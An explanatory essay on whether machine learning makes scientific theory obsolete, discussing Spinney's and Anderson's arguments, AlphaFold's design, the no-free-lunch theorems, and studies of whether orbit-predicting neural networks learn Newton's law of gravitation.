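# Laura Spinney's 2022 essay on post-theory science and its central argument

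## The essay and the question it asks

In *Are we witnessing the dawn of post-theory science?* (2022), Laura Spinney asks whether science still needs theories, now that computer programs predict some things better than any theory does. Spinney is a British science journalist and novelist who wrote *Pale Rider*, a history of the 1918 influenza pandemic. The essay first appeared on 9 January in The Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, but several commentators cite it as a Guardian article because the two papers then shared a website. This account of her argument relies on the essay's opening paragraph, which is on her own site, and on published commentary.

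Spinney starts with Isaac Newton. As she tells it, he experimented, analysed his data and found a fixed relation between force, mass and acceleration, F = ma. She calls this the law about gravity, but Newton's law of gravitation is a separate law. He used the equation to predict how other objects would behave, and his predictions were right, though not always precise enough for later physicists.

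The subtitle gives the usual name for this way of working: hypothesise, predict, test. A scientist proposes how some part of the world works, derives a prediction from the proposal, and tests it. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis needs repair or replacement, but if it succeeds, the scientist also has a possible explanation for the result. Spinney asks whether machine learning has made this method obsolete. Her examples include Facebook, whose software forecasts what its users will respond to, and AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's folded shape from the sequence of its chemical units. Both predict well, but neither provides an explanation for its answers.

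### Theories, neural networks and black boxes

Philosophers have never agreed on what a theory is. *The power of theory in the life sciences* (Fine, Creeggan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main definitions. For Karl Popper and Carl Hempel, a theory was a structured set of statements expressing natural laws, which people could use to explain and predict. Philip Kitcher wanted a small set of principles that explains more and more events. In *The Explanatory Role of Machine Learning in Molecular Biology*, the philosopher of biology Fridolin Gross uses a looser definition, counting as theory whatever looks for the underlying causes of things and uses that understanding to predict and intervene. The sense relevant to Spinney's question is close to Gross's. A theory is a general account of how something works that people can grasp and derive predictions from. F = ma is a theory in this sense,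 but a table recording how far one spring stretched under each of twenty weights is not, however accurate it is. Post-theory science would rely on accurate prediction and no longer seek such accounts.

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the program's outputs fit them. *How scientists are brought back into science* (Boon, 2020) takes from a textbook a much smaller example of the same principle, predicting a car's price from past sales. In a simple version, the price is $y = w_1x + w_0$, where $x$ is one attribute of the car. A person chose the straight line, and the computer only has to find the values of $w_1$ and $w_0$ that bring it closest to the recorded prices.

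A neural network replaces the straight line with something far more flexible. It consists of layers of simple units, and each unit multiplies the numbers arriving from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Succi and Coveney (2019), in *Big data*, write the output of unit $i$ as

$$y_i = f\Big(\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j\Big)$$

where the $x_j$ are the incoming numbers, the $W_{ij}$ are the weights and $f$ is typically an S-shaped curve. Training compares the network's final outputs $y_i$ with the right answers $Y_i$ and adds up the discrepancies into a total error, $E(W) = \sum_i d(y_i, Y_i)$, where $d$ measures how far apart two values are. It then changes the weights so as to make $E$ smaller, and repeats. A network can have millions of weights or more. At no point does anyone write down a rule for what makes a car expensive.

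The result is a black box whose outputs people can check but whose workings they cannot readily follow. All the weights can be read, but they do not usually correspond to recognisable parts of the thing under study. Boon adopts a stricter definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person who does not know everything relevant to how it reaches its result, and *essentially* opaque if that person, given human limits, could never know it.

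Gross distinguishes the complaint that nobody understands the model from the complaint that using it doesn't help anybody understand the world better. People tend to treat the two as one. Spinney's question concerns the second more than the first, because an engineer might one day account for every weight in a network and still be unable to explain the phenomenon it predicts.

### Anderson's forecast of 2008

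Spinney was returning to a claim that Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of the technology magazine Wired, had made in the summer of 2008. His article bore the title "The End of Theory: The Data Deluge Makes the Scientific Method Obsolete". Boon and Princeton CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), a post on a university technology-policy blog, reprint long passages from it, and *Does the future have a theory?* (2008), a commentary on a bioethics site, summarises the whole. From these, Anderson's reasoning runs roughly like this:

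1. Quantity changes the method. Smaller stores of data resemble a folder, a filing cabinet or a library. At the scale of petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) the comparisons run out, and analysts must treat the data mathematically first and look for context later.
2. Google already works this way. It does not know why one web page is better than another. If the statistics of incoming links favour a page, that is good enough.
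3. The same goes for human behaviour. Companies can record what people do in great detail, so the question of why they do it drops out. "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves."
4. Scientists have insisted on models because a correlation between X and Y might be a coincidence. They wanted to know the mechanism connecting the two before they trusted the data.
5. The models are flawed anyway. Newton's was a crude approximation, quantum mechanics is probably a caricature too, and physicists have drifted into theories that they cannot afford to test. In biology, the schoolbook story of dominant and recessive genes turned out to be a great simplification.

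Anderson concludes that correlation is enough. Scientists can stop looking for models and let statistical algorithms search the data for patterns.

Boon imagines Robert Boyle and Joseph Gay-Lussac feeding their measurements of the pressure, volume and temperature of gases into a learning machine. The machine would have fitted a function to the data and used it to predict the pressure under new conditions. Scientists would have had no gas laws or gas constant, and no need for the idea of colliding molecules. Robert Hooke's springs would have had a separate function, and no one would have tried to bring the two under common principles. On Anderson's view, science would have lost nothing of value by doing without these laws, ideas and principles.

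His claim about coincidence is the weakest step in his argument. As Princeton CITP points out, more data can solve the problem of coincidence. The harder problem is finding out what kind of causation is at work. Suppose people who eat spinach have stronger muscles. Spinach may build muscle. Or people in poor health, whose muscles are weak, may dislike spinach, perhaps because it harms them, in which case advising everyone to eat more would do damage. Or an illness may cause both the weakness and the dislike. A billion more dietary records might not rule out any of these explanations, whereas an experiment that changed people's diets could begin to separate them. Princeton CITP also argues that the physics example supports the opposite conclusion, because if theorists went wrong for lack of data, abundant data should make theory more useful.

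Even coincidence is harder to eliminate than Anderson supposed. In the textbook case, the uncertainty in an average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ observations, so four times the data halves it. Succi and Coveney object that this requires independent observations with a finite spread, and that complex systems such as turbulent air or financial markets often break both conditions. For measures that depend heavily on rare, extreme events, the uncertainty may shrink only as $N^{-1/q}$, where $q$ grows with the weight the measure gives to those events. With $q = 8$, halving the uncertainty takes 256 times the data.

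They also cite a proof by Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo that false correlations increasingly outnumber true ones as a dataset grows. This is compatible with Princeton CITP's point, which concerns a single correlation that someone already suspects, not the results of testing every pair. A thousand unrelated quantities form 499,500 pairs, and a test that wrongly accepts one coincidence in twenty will accept about 25,000 of them.

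Anderson credited Peter Norvig, Google's research director, with a version of the claim that models are dispensable because they are wrong. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig denies saying this and disagrees with it. He had told Wired's fact-checkers something milder, that if a model is going to be wrong anyway, a computer might as well learn one quickly from the data instead of a person labouring over it. Norvig also reports that when he asked Anderson about the article later that summer, Anderson answered, "I was going for a reaction," which would mean that Anderson himself did not believe the boldest version of his thesis.

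Norvig argues that theory is "expanding into new forms". In messy domains, especially those involving people, he expects no equation as short as F = ma, and he would have scientists use large amounts of data to estimate complicated models instead. Under the definition given above, a model too complicated for anyone to grasp is not a theory, so Norvig and Anderson disagree partly about what the word "theory" means. The physicist Sean Carroll had a more basic disagreement with Anderson, about the purpose of science. In *What Good is a Theory?*, Carroll (2008) holds that hypotheses are "the whole point", because theory is how people understand the world.

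### Where Spinney parts from Anderson

Spinney had a stronger example to consider than Anderson did. His main example was a search engine that ranked web pages, but by 2022 AlphaFold was predicting protein structures, which are scientific results in their own right. She still did not endorse his forecast. In a passage quoted by the blogger ctwardy, she writes that it "looks to have been premature", or that perhaps his thesis "was itself an oversimplification". She gives several reasons why theory "refuses to die", and says they force us to ask how best to acquire knowledge.

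Spinney's "or maybe" leaves open whether the forecast was premature or oversimplified. A premature forecast may still come true, in which case theory has survived only for now. But if data and theory were wrongly framed as a choice, the forecast was oversimplified, and better machines would not make it correct.

She is also closer to Anderson on the premises than on the conclusion. In the same passage she describes Facebook and AlphaFold as "theory-free prediction engines". A theory-free method supposedly learns from data without prior ideas about the subject, which is roughly how Anderson pictured such tools. Spinney denies that their success has put an end to theory, but in this passage she does not dispute that they work without it.

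One of Spinney's examples fits poorly with the idea of a contest between theory and black-box models, because in it the models are helping to repair a theory. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths has used neural networks to look for gaps in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of how people make risky choices.

### First reactions

The harshest response came on the day of publication. *Is the Rhetoric of AI just a Cover for Big Tech?* (2022), a post on a philosophy blog, accuses Spinney of sensationalism that exploits common anxieties and misperceptions about AI. The blogger's main evidence is her remark that neural networks learn "without having to be fed explicit instructions". The blogger objects that people give every such program its starting assumptions, methods and goals, and that terms like "machine learning" are marketing for what used to be plain data mining.

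ctwardy found the essay "more self-aware than the headline" and argued with its examples instead. One of them is that machines predict better than professionals. ctwardy replies that the psychologist Paul Meehl had shown simple linear formulas outpredicting clinicians decades earlier, so a victory of this kind may only expose a discipline with bad theory. It is a fair point about psychology, though it would be odd to say the same of protein chemistry.

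On 22 January another blogger discussed AlphaFold directly. *Machine Learning is being used to drive scientific process* (2022) treats machine learning as "simply another tool", comparable to a microscope. It argues that AlphaFold spared scientists thousands of slow experiments, but that they still have to decide what to do with the structures. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks scientists will soon be redundant. It is a weaker argument for theory, because a biologist can use a predicted structure without asking why the protein folds that way. A shorter notice from the same month, *Post-theory?* (2022), says only that the essay makes some valid points, and mentions it alongside Anderson's article and Bernard Stiegler's book *Automated Society*.

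The charge of sensationalism later appeared in academic philosophy. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, groups Spinney with Anderson among writers who think machine learning could end or replace theorising, and calls their visions "far more sensationalist" than most working scientists would accept. This is a reasonable description of Anderson in 2008, but it fits Spinney badly because she called his forecast premature and possibly misconceived. Gross more carefully cites her only as having discussed the question.

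The headline and subtitle do invite the charge of sensationalism, since both suggest that an era may be over. The sentence about explicit instructions does not support that charge. Gross's paper is not sensational, and it describes machine learning in almost the same words, as solving tasks "not by explicit instructions, but by learning from data". But the blogger's underlying objection still holds. In the car-price example, someone chose the straight line before the computer was given any sales data. If people make choices like that for every learning program, "theory-free" is the part of Spinney's description most open to doubt.

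## Whether machine learning can do without theory

Calling a program "theory-free" can mean that its builders used no prior ideas about the subject, that the trained program contains nothing a scientist would recognise as a theory, or that its users get predictions without explanations. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a team could use a great deal of chemistry to design a network and still get weights that correspond to nothing in chemistry.

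Spinney's contrast between prediction and explanation requires only that users get predictions without explanations. If AlphaFold gives biologists accurate protein shapes without explaining them, the contrast holds no matter how much biology went into the program. But her phrase "theory-free prediction engines" also suggests that such programs are built without theory, which Andrews disputes.

### The argument from induction

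Andrews uses "theory" broadly, for any prior knowledge or conception of the thing under study. The argument goes like this:

1. Generalising from observed cases to new ones takes more than observations. As David Hume argued in the 18th century, no number of past sunrises makes it certain that the sun will rise tomorrow. Even counting them as repetitions of one event requires a concept of a sunrise.
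2. Machine learning generalises from cases. It extracts statistical patterns from training examples and extends them to new ones.
3. So machine learning needs background assumptions too, whether or not anyone states them.
4. Anyone who calls it theory-free must therefore either revise the usual account of induction or drop the claim. Andrews would drop it, mainly because of the harm the belief does to research.

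To support step 3, Andrews cites the no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert developed in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with an example in which someone predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. Over three days there are $2^3 = 8$ possible histories. A prediction method specifies a guess for each of seven situations (one before the first bowl, two before the second and four before the third), so there are $2^7 = 128$ possible methods.

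For example, two of them guess T on the first day. After that, one predicts that each day's bowl will be like the previous day's, and the other predicts the opposite.

| Actual history | Mistakes if predicting "same as yesterday" | Mistakes if predicting "opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
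| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each method makes 12 mistakes in 24 guesses. It gets every guess right in one history and every guess wrong in another, and it makes one mistake in each of three histories and two in each of the other three. The same holds for all 128 methods, because every guess is right if the bowl turns out one way and wrong if it turns out the other. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method has an expected error of 1/2.

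Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. The problem is his assumption that all histories are equally likely, which means that after two tasty bowls, or even a thousand, the next still has only a fifty-fifty chance of being tasty. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, so no method does better than another. Wolpert answered that anyone who believes in a more regular world has to justify that belief. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has to justify his own assumption and never did.

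They keep a weaker result that doesn't depend on it. For any method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Every such method therefore has an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that lead it to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. They add that many standard algorithms don't work from data alone. The user also supplies a model, like the straight line in the car-price example, and mathematicians can then prove that the algorithm performs well relative to that model.

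The weaker result is enough for Andrews's step 3, but it does not show that the assumptions must form a theory, meaning a general account that people can grasp. For example, someone who expects today's bowl of oats to be like yesterday's has an inductive bias, even if they know nothing about oats.

### What went into AlphaFold

Whether a program relies on knowledge of its subject therefore depends on how people built it. AlphaFold 2, the version Spinney was writing about, is Andrews's main example of machine learning that succeeded because of theory.

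A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape into which it folds largely determines what it does. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 100,000 proteins had known structures, compared with billions of known sequences. Simulating the physics had proved very hard even for moderate-sized proteins, so the team at DeepMind combined ideas from physics with evidence from evolution.

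The program searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences position by position. *Starting at Go*, an article on how machine learning came to dominate structure prediction, explains why this helps. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, even if they are far apart along the chain. If positions 20 and 90 keep changing together, they may well be neighbours. The designers took this idea from evolutionary biology, but had the network learn the relationships from data instead of giving it a formula for measuring the correlations. During training, they hid parts of the alignment and had the network fill them in. The program depends heavily on this information. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when an alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences.

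When it can, AlphaFold also uses the atomic coordinates of a few similar proteins as templates. This relies on the biological knowledge that related proteins tend to have similar shapes, and on coordinates that come from years of laboratory work. Templates help, but AlphaFold can often predict a structure accurately even when no similar one is known.

**The architecture.** The first part of the network maintains a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. If the entries are to describe a single object in space, the distances have to satisfy the triangle inequality,

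$$d_{ij} \le d_{ik} + d_{kj}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between amino acids $i$ and $j$. The designers therefore arranged the calculation in triangles, so that the entries for two sides help to revise the entry for the third. This is geometry more than biology, and would apply equally well to three towns on a map. Chemistry comes in with the second part of the network, which represents each amino acid as a small rigid body based on the known arrangement of its backbone atoms, and then moves these bodies into place.

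Training mainly penalises the distance between predicted and true atom positions. In a later stage, the team used textbook chemistry to add a penalty for bonds between neighbouring amino acids with a geometry that real proteins do not have. The penalty only discourages these errors, so a separate physics program removes those that remain. This final step does not make the structures measurably more accurate.

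All this makes "theory-free" a poor description of how DeepMind built AlphaFold, but Andrews's description of it as deeply theory-laden also needs some qualification. Jumper and colleagues write that they used a physical and geometric inductive bias with "minimal imposition of handcrafted features". Their example is hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that help hold a folded protein together. AlphaFold places them well without being given the scoring rule a theorist would have written, because it learned a substitute from examples.

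AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures far more accurately than any earlier method. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP14, a blind test on recently solved but unpublished structures. Its median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. On 3,144 later protein chains without a close template in the training data, the median error was 1.46 ångströms. AlphaFold 2 did much worse on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other, different chains.

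*Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a 2025 review, ranks AlphaFold 2 among the most important methods for predicting protein structure and notes that its predictions cover the full protein sets of 48 organisms. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. But not all later programs have needed the same components. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* distinguishes predictors that use alignments from those, such as ESMFold, that use a protein language model instead. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in 2024, relies less on alignments than its predecessor and drops most of the special treatment of chemical bonds. Some of the biology in AlphaFold 2 was evidently useful for predicting structures but not necessary.

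### How far the example generalises

Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, take a position between Andrews and the believers in theory-free science. They accept that DeepMind drew on biology to design AlphaFold. However, they describe the network as making three successive predictions, from one level of protein structure to the next, which doesn't match the design that Jumper and colleagues published. They argue more generally that people who build a learning program may use theory of the subject but often don't need to. The same procedure adjusts the weights whether the data concern cancer or finance. An engineer may choose a type of network because the data are images, whether they show cats or moles on skin.

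One of their examples is detecting psychiatric disorders from brain scans. With older methods, researchers had to choose the features the program would use, such as the thickness of the cortex, because they already knew that these mattered. Newer networks work directly from the pixels. People still rely on knowledge of the subject when they decide what to record and how to label it, and so do scientists when they try to use the result. In one cancer study, researchers compared a program's classifications of mutations with a standard catalogue of gene functions. The processes most strongly associated with its "cancer-causing" label were ones that experiments had already linked to cancer, which gave biologists some idea of what the program had learned.

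Andrews would count the labelling and the checking as theory. No scientific use of machine learning is theory-free under a definition that broad, but we then learn little from that conclusion about how much a network's builders need to know. Termine and colleagues give the more useful account because it allows that amount to differ between AlphaFold and a brain scanner.

Andrews's other case illustrates what can go wrong when researchers think they are working without theory. Biologists can now measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. Each cell is then a point in a space with one dimension per gene, which nobody can picture. Programs called t-SNE and UMAP reduce this space to a flat plot in which similar cells should form clusters. Andrews says people promote the method as data-driven and free of human bias, and then mistake artefacts of the plotting for biological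 discoveries.

*The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest in the two-dimensional plot, and scored the difference from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average was consistently above 0.7, and at 0.7 a cell keeps only about 14 of its 30 neighbours. Groups of cells that were all close together in the full data looked the same in the plot as groups that were all far apart. Some distortion is unavoidable, since by the paper's calculation, keeping the distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions.

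In their most striking demonstration, they forced the data into the shape of an elephant, which did as well as the standard plots, or better, on two measures of accuracy. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but rejected the conclusion. They argue that both measures concern distances, whereas biologists mostly want to know which cells belong together. When they predicted a cell's type from its neighbours in the plot, they were right more than 90% of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% with the elephant. They agree that t-SNE and UMAP plots distort distances and that nobody should base further calculations on the plots, but still recommend them for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers should then check against the full data.

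So the plots are less of a failure than Andrews suggests, and they are hard to compare with AlphaFold. AlphaFold predicts something that a laboratory can measure, and its training data contained the right answers, whereas an exploratory plot usually has no known right answer to match. A difference in theory may therefore not be the main reason AlphaFold did better. The case does support Andrews's warning about hidden assumptions. t-SNE and UMAP have built-in assumptions about which relationships between cells are worth preserving, and a researcher who believes that the plots come from the data alone is unlikely to check them.

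### Theory in the design, no explanation for the user

Andrews also criticises philosophers who think that machine-learning models lack the concepts needed to explain anything. Florian Boge, as Andrews reports his view, argues that a computer simulation starts from a conception of the thing under study, whereas deep learning starts only from a conception of the data. For example, the equation for a weight on a spring has one symbol for the weight's position and another for friction, while a single number inside a large network usually represents no such property. Srećković, Berber and Filipović argue similarly that machine-learning models make no assumptions about mechanisms, so nothing supports a causal reading of the correlations they contain.

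Andrews replies that this describes either a straw man or machine learning done badly. The reply is convincing about how DeepMind designed AlphaFold, but it does not answer Boge's worry about the finished model. Knowledge went into the design, but people may not be able to extract it from the model in a form they can use.

AlphaFold itself provides an example. Some proteins fold only in the presence of haem, the iron-containing molecule that binds oxygen in blood. Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold can predict the shapes of such proteins accurately without any information about the haem, because its training data included structures of this kind. An explanation of why the protein has that shape would have to include the haem, which AlphaFold's prediction leaves out.

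The DeepMind team extracted 192 intermediate structures from the network's calculation for a single protein and could watch the prediction improve step by step. These steps don't show how a real protein folds, because the part of the network that builds the structure starts with every amino acid at the same point and lets the chain break along the way, neither of which happens in a real protein.

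A program can therefore incorporate a lot of theory and still not explain what it predicts. It may help explain something else, since knowing a protein's structure helps a biologist work out how the protein does its job. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, reports the philosopher Emily Sullivan's more hopeful view that even an opaque model can provide understanding if enough evidence connects it to the real phenomenon. For AlphaFold, the blind tests are strong evidence that the shapes are right, but not that anything in the network corresponds to the process of folding. The planetary-orbit experiments tested for a similar gap between accurate predictions and the laws behind them.

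Andrews is right in one respect to group Spinney with Anderson, since both described certain programs as working without theory, which is wrong for AlphaFold. But Spinney's doubt about whether prediction is enough applies to AlphaFold even though the program does use theory.

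## What accurate prediction can leave unexplained

The apple story in the opening of Spinney's essay is about Newton's law of gravitation, not his second law, $F = ma$. Scientific American's *What's the real story with Newton and the apple?* quotes an account by his friend William Stukeley, published in 1752, in which a falling apple brought "the notion of gravitation" into Newton's mind. Newton needed both laws to work out how fast an apple falls.

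The second law relates any force on an object of mass $m$ to the acceleration $a$ that results. The force may come from a magnet, a spring or a shove, and the law does not give its size. The law of gravitation gives the size of one particular force, the pull between two masses $M$ and $m$ whose centres are a distance $r$ apart:

$$F = \frac{GMm}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant that physicists measure in the laboratory. On its own, this doesn't determine how anything moves. But if gravity is the only force on the apple, the two expressions for $F$ must be equal:

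$$ma = \frac{GMm}{r^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{GM}{r^2}$$

The apple's mass cancels out, so a heavy apple and a light one fall at the same rate. With the Earth's mass ($5.97 \times 10^{24}$ kg) for $M$ and its radius ($6.37 \times 10^6$ m) for $r$, the acceleration at the surface is about 9.8 m/s².

The same formula covers the Moon, which is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is. Its acceleration should therefore be about $60^2 = 3{,}600$ times smaller, or 0.0027 m/s². Astronomers can check this without using the law of gravity. An object moving in a circle of radius $r$ in time $T$ accelerates towards the centre at $4\pi^2 r/T^2$. For the Moon, which takes 27.3 days to complete an orbit, this also gives 0.0027 m/s².

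Someone who had only timed falling apples could have fitted the curve $d = 4.9\,t^2$ to the distances and predicted the next apple's fall very well. But the curve contains neither the Earth's mass nor the distance to its centre, so it can't be used to predict the Moon's motion. Newton's theory of gravity includes both, so it can be used for the Moon and, with the Sun's mass in place of the Earth's, for the planets.

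### A network that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions without knowing why they moved that way. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits gets any further than Kepler did. They used a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, which learns to predict the next item in a sequence. It had 109 million adjustable numbers and was trained only on planets' positions at regular intervals, taken from 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each.

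The network predicted very well on new solar systems, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. At 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

The team then tested the network's inductive bias, which shows most clearly when a network has to learn a new task from very few examples. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples each. In every dataset, the quantity to predict was a simple function of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine the rest of the orbit in Newtonian mechanics. They retrained a copy of the network on each dataset and looked at its predictions for other orbits. A network with a Newtonian bias should make similar predictions for orbits in which these quantities are similar. This network often made similar predictions for very different orbits and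 different predictions for very similar ones.

They also tested whether the network could predict forces. After they retrained it on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, it predicted the remaining forces poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they ran the network's force predictions through a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which the force doesn't depend on distance. When they ran the same search on predictions from a simple comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law all five times.

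That comparison is a little unfair. A planet's mass cancels out of $a = GM/r^2$, so its orbit around a much heavier sun contains almost no information about that mass, which is needed to calculate the force on the planet. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by giving the network two true force values from each test orbit, but they gave the comparison program the masses themselves. Two of their other results avoid the problem. In the solar-system test, they removed the masses by rescaling the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. Both bodies then move noticeably, so their paths do contain information about the masses, but the formula still came out wrong, as $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$.

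One reason such a good predictor did not contain the law is that it did not need it. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another and generated every orbit from Kepler's equation, so predicting an ellipse was always exactly right. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks that had learned to predict moves chose legal ones more than 99% of the time. When the team retrained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but in ways that left the legal next moves correct, so it had kept enough information about the board to do its original task.

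A smaller experiment tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three chatbot models from 2025. Each received a planet's positions and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the models' training data. Later models may do better.

### How the network can be made more Newtonian

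In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) made three changes to this kind of network and got it to represent forces. They used a simpler dataset, in which a single planet orbits a sun of fixed mass.

Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring bins as no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. Liu and colleagues found that even after training, its internal representation matched the true coordinates only roughly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. A network that can't represent distances accurately is unlikely to learn the $1/r^2$ law of gravity, so Liu and colleagues used the continuous coordinates themselves as inputs.

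With continuous coordinates, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off. Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat bins at every dataset size they tried.

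**A short memory.** Even then, the network fitted ellipses. The last change was to let it use only the two most recent positions instead of 100. In Newtonian mechanics two are enough if the time step $\Delta t$ is short, because

$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{next}} \approx 2\,\mathbf{r}_{\text{now}} - \mathbf{r}_{\text{previous}} + \mathbf{a}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration $\mathbf{a}$ bends it towards the sun. Two points are too few to determine an ellipse, so the network needs other information to get the acceleration.

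Liu and colleagues then checked how well they could read various quantities off the network's internal activity:

| Positions available | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the longer memory, which fitted ellipses, also predicted better, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by accuracy alone would have picked the one without Newton's law. This seems to me the most awkward result for post-theory science in either study, because it shows that choosing the model that predicts best can mean rejecting the one that contains the explanation.

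Liu and colleagues call their changes minimal, but they chose a memory of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. They also knew to look for forces, and the network did not produce an explicit law. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier project in which Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion, including $F = ma$, into a network and recovered the law of gravitation, $F = GMm/r^2$, from orbital data. These results are encouraging for people who want to use machine learning to find laws, but in each case the researchers supplied some of the theory beforehand.

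The researchers also disagree about method. Vafa and colleagues point out that reading a quantity off a network's activity doesn't prove that the network uses it, so they tested behaviour on new tasks. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training data, and checking whether it does would be the more convincing test.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, explain why even a perfect account of how a network works would not explain the phenomenon it predicts. Accurate predictions show that the network's outputs match the world's, and a faithful explanation describes how the network produces them, but neither shows that the world works in the same way. For example, it is correct to say that the long-memory network fits an ellipse, but planets don't fit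 ellipses to their past positions. Oh and Jin accept that such an account can suggest hypotheses, which scientists then have to test by other means, and that accuracy is enough for anyone who only wants to believe the predictions.

### Explanation or testing as a reason for trust

Believing a model's predictions can be risky if nobody knows when they will fail. In a reply to Spinney, ctwardy disagrees with the data scientist Cassie Kozyrkov, who argues that testing is better than explaining, since we trust other people even though they can't explain what their brains are doing. ctwardy answers that we trust people because we basically know how they fail, whereas neural networks can fail in quite different ways, so we need explanations to anticipate their failures.

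The example of gravity gives this argument some support. The curve $d = 4.9\,t^2$ would pass every test on the ground. At a height of 400 km, roughly where the International Space Station orbits, $a = GM/r^2$ is about 8.7 m/s², more than a tenth lower than on the ground. A physicist with the theory can calculate where the curve goes wrong before dropping anything at that height, while someone with only the curve would have to take measurements there.

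Checking a prediction directly may be impossible or impractical. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, discuss cosmologists who train a network to imitate a physical simulation that is too slow to run as often as they need. No finite set of tests can cover all the possible starting conditions. If two experiments rely on such an imitation, and one gives the expected result while the other gives a startling one about the mass of neutrinos, only the startling result is likely to be checked with the slow, full simulation. Errors that agree with expectations therefore survive. Hogg and Villar call this confirmation bias and see no simple fix. Fully explainable methods would largely solve the problem, but Hogg and Villar don't expect to have any soon.

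Even a well-tested network can mislead when scientists combine its outputs. Suppose a network estimates the ages of 10,000 stars, and each estimate has a random error of 10% and a shared bias of 1%. For one star, the bias hardly matters. In the average age of all 10,000, the random error shrinks to 0.1%, but the bias stays at 1%, which is ten times as large. Hogg and Villar warn that astronomers, sometimes including themselves, publish catalogues made this way.

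Yet Hogg and Villar think scientists can use some tools without fully understanding them. Astronomers make very precise measurements with infrared detectors without knowing the solid-state physics in detail. They can treat a network the same way if it handles a part of the project that needs to work but that nobody is trying to understand. For example, cosmologists have to remove the glow of the Milky Way to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and a flexible network does this well. Scientists can also use a network to suggest new materials, since a laboratory can test a suggestion wherever it came from. But Hogg and Villar think a project's main question does require understanding. In their view, Edwin Hubble's discovery of the expanding universe would have mattered little if he had merely announced a network that predicted the redshifts of galaxies.

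Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, make the best case for testing. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world to make pictures of black holes. Its data are so sparse that many different pictures would fit them, and nobody can observe a black hole up close to see which is right. The analysis also takes years. The team published its first picture in 2019 from 2017 observations, and a picture from the 2021 data only in 2025. Machine learning could speed this up. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can establish whether an opaque method is reliable from its performance, as they would with an instrument, provided that other methods give independent checks on its results. With those checks, they see little need to understand the method's inner workings.

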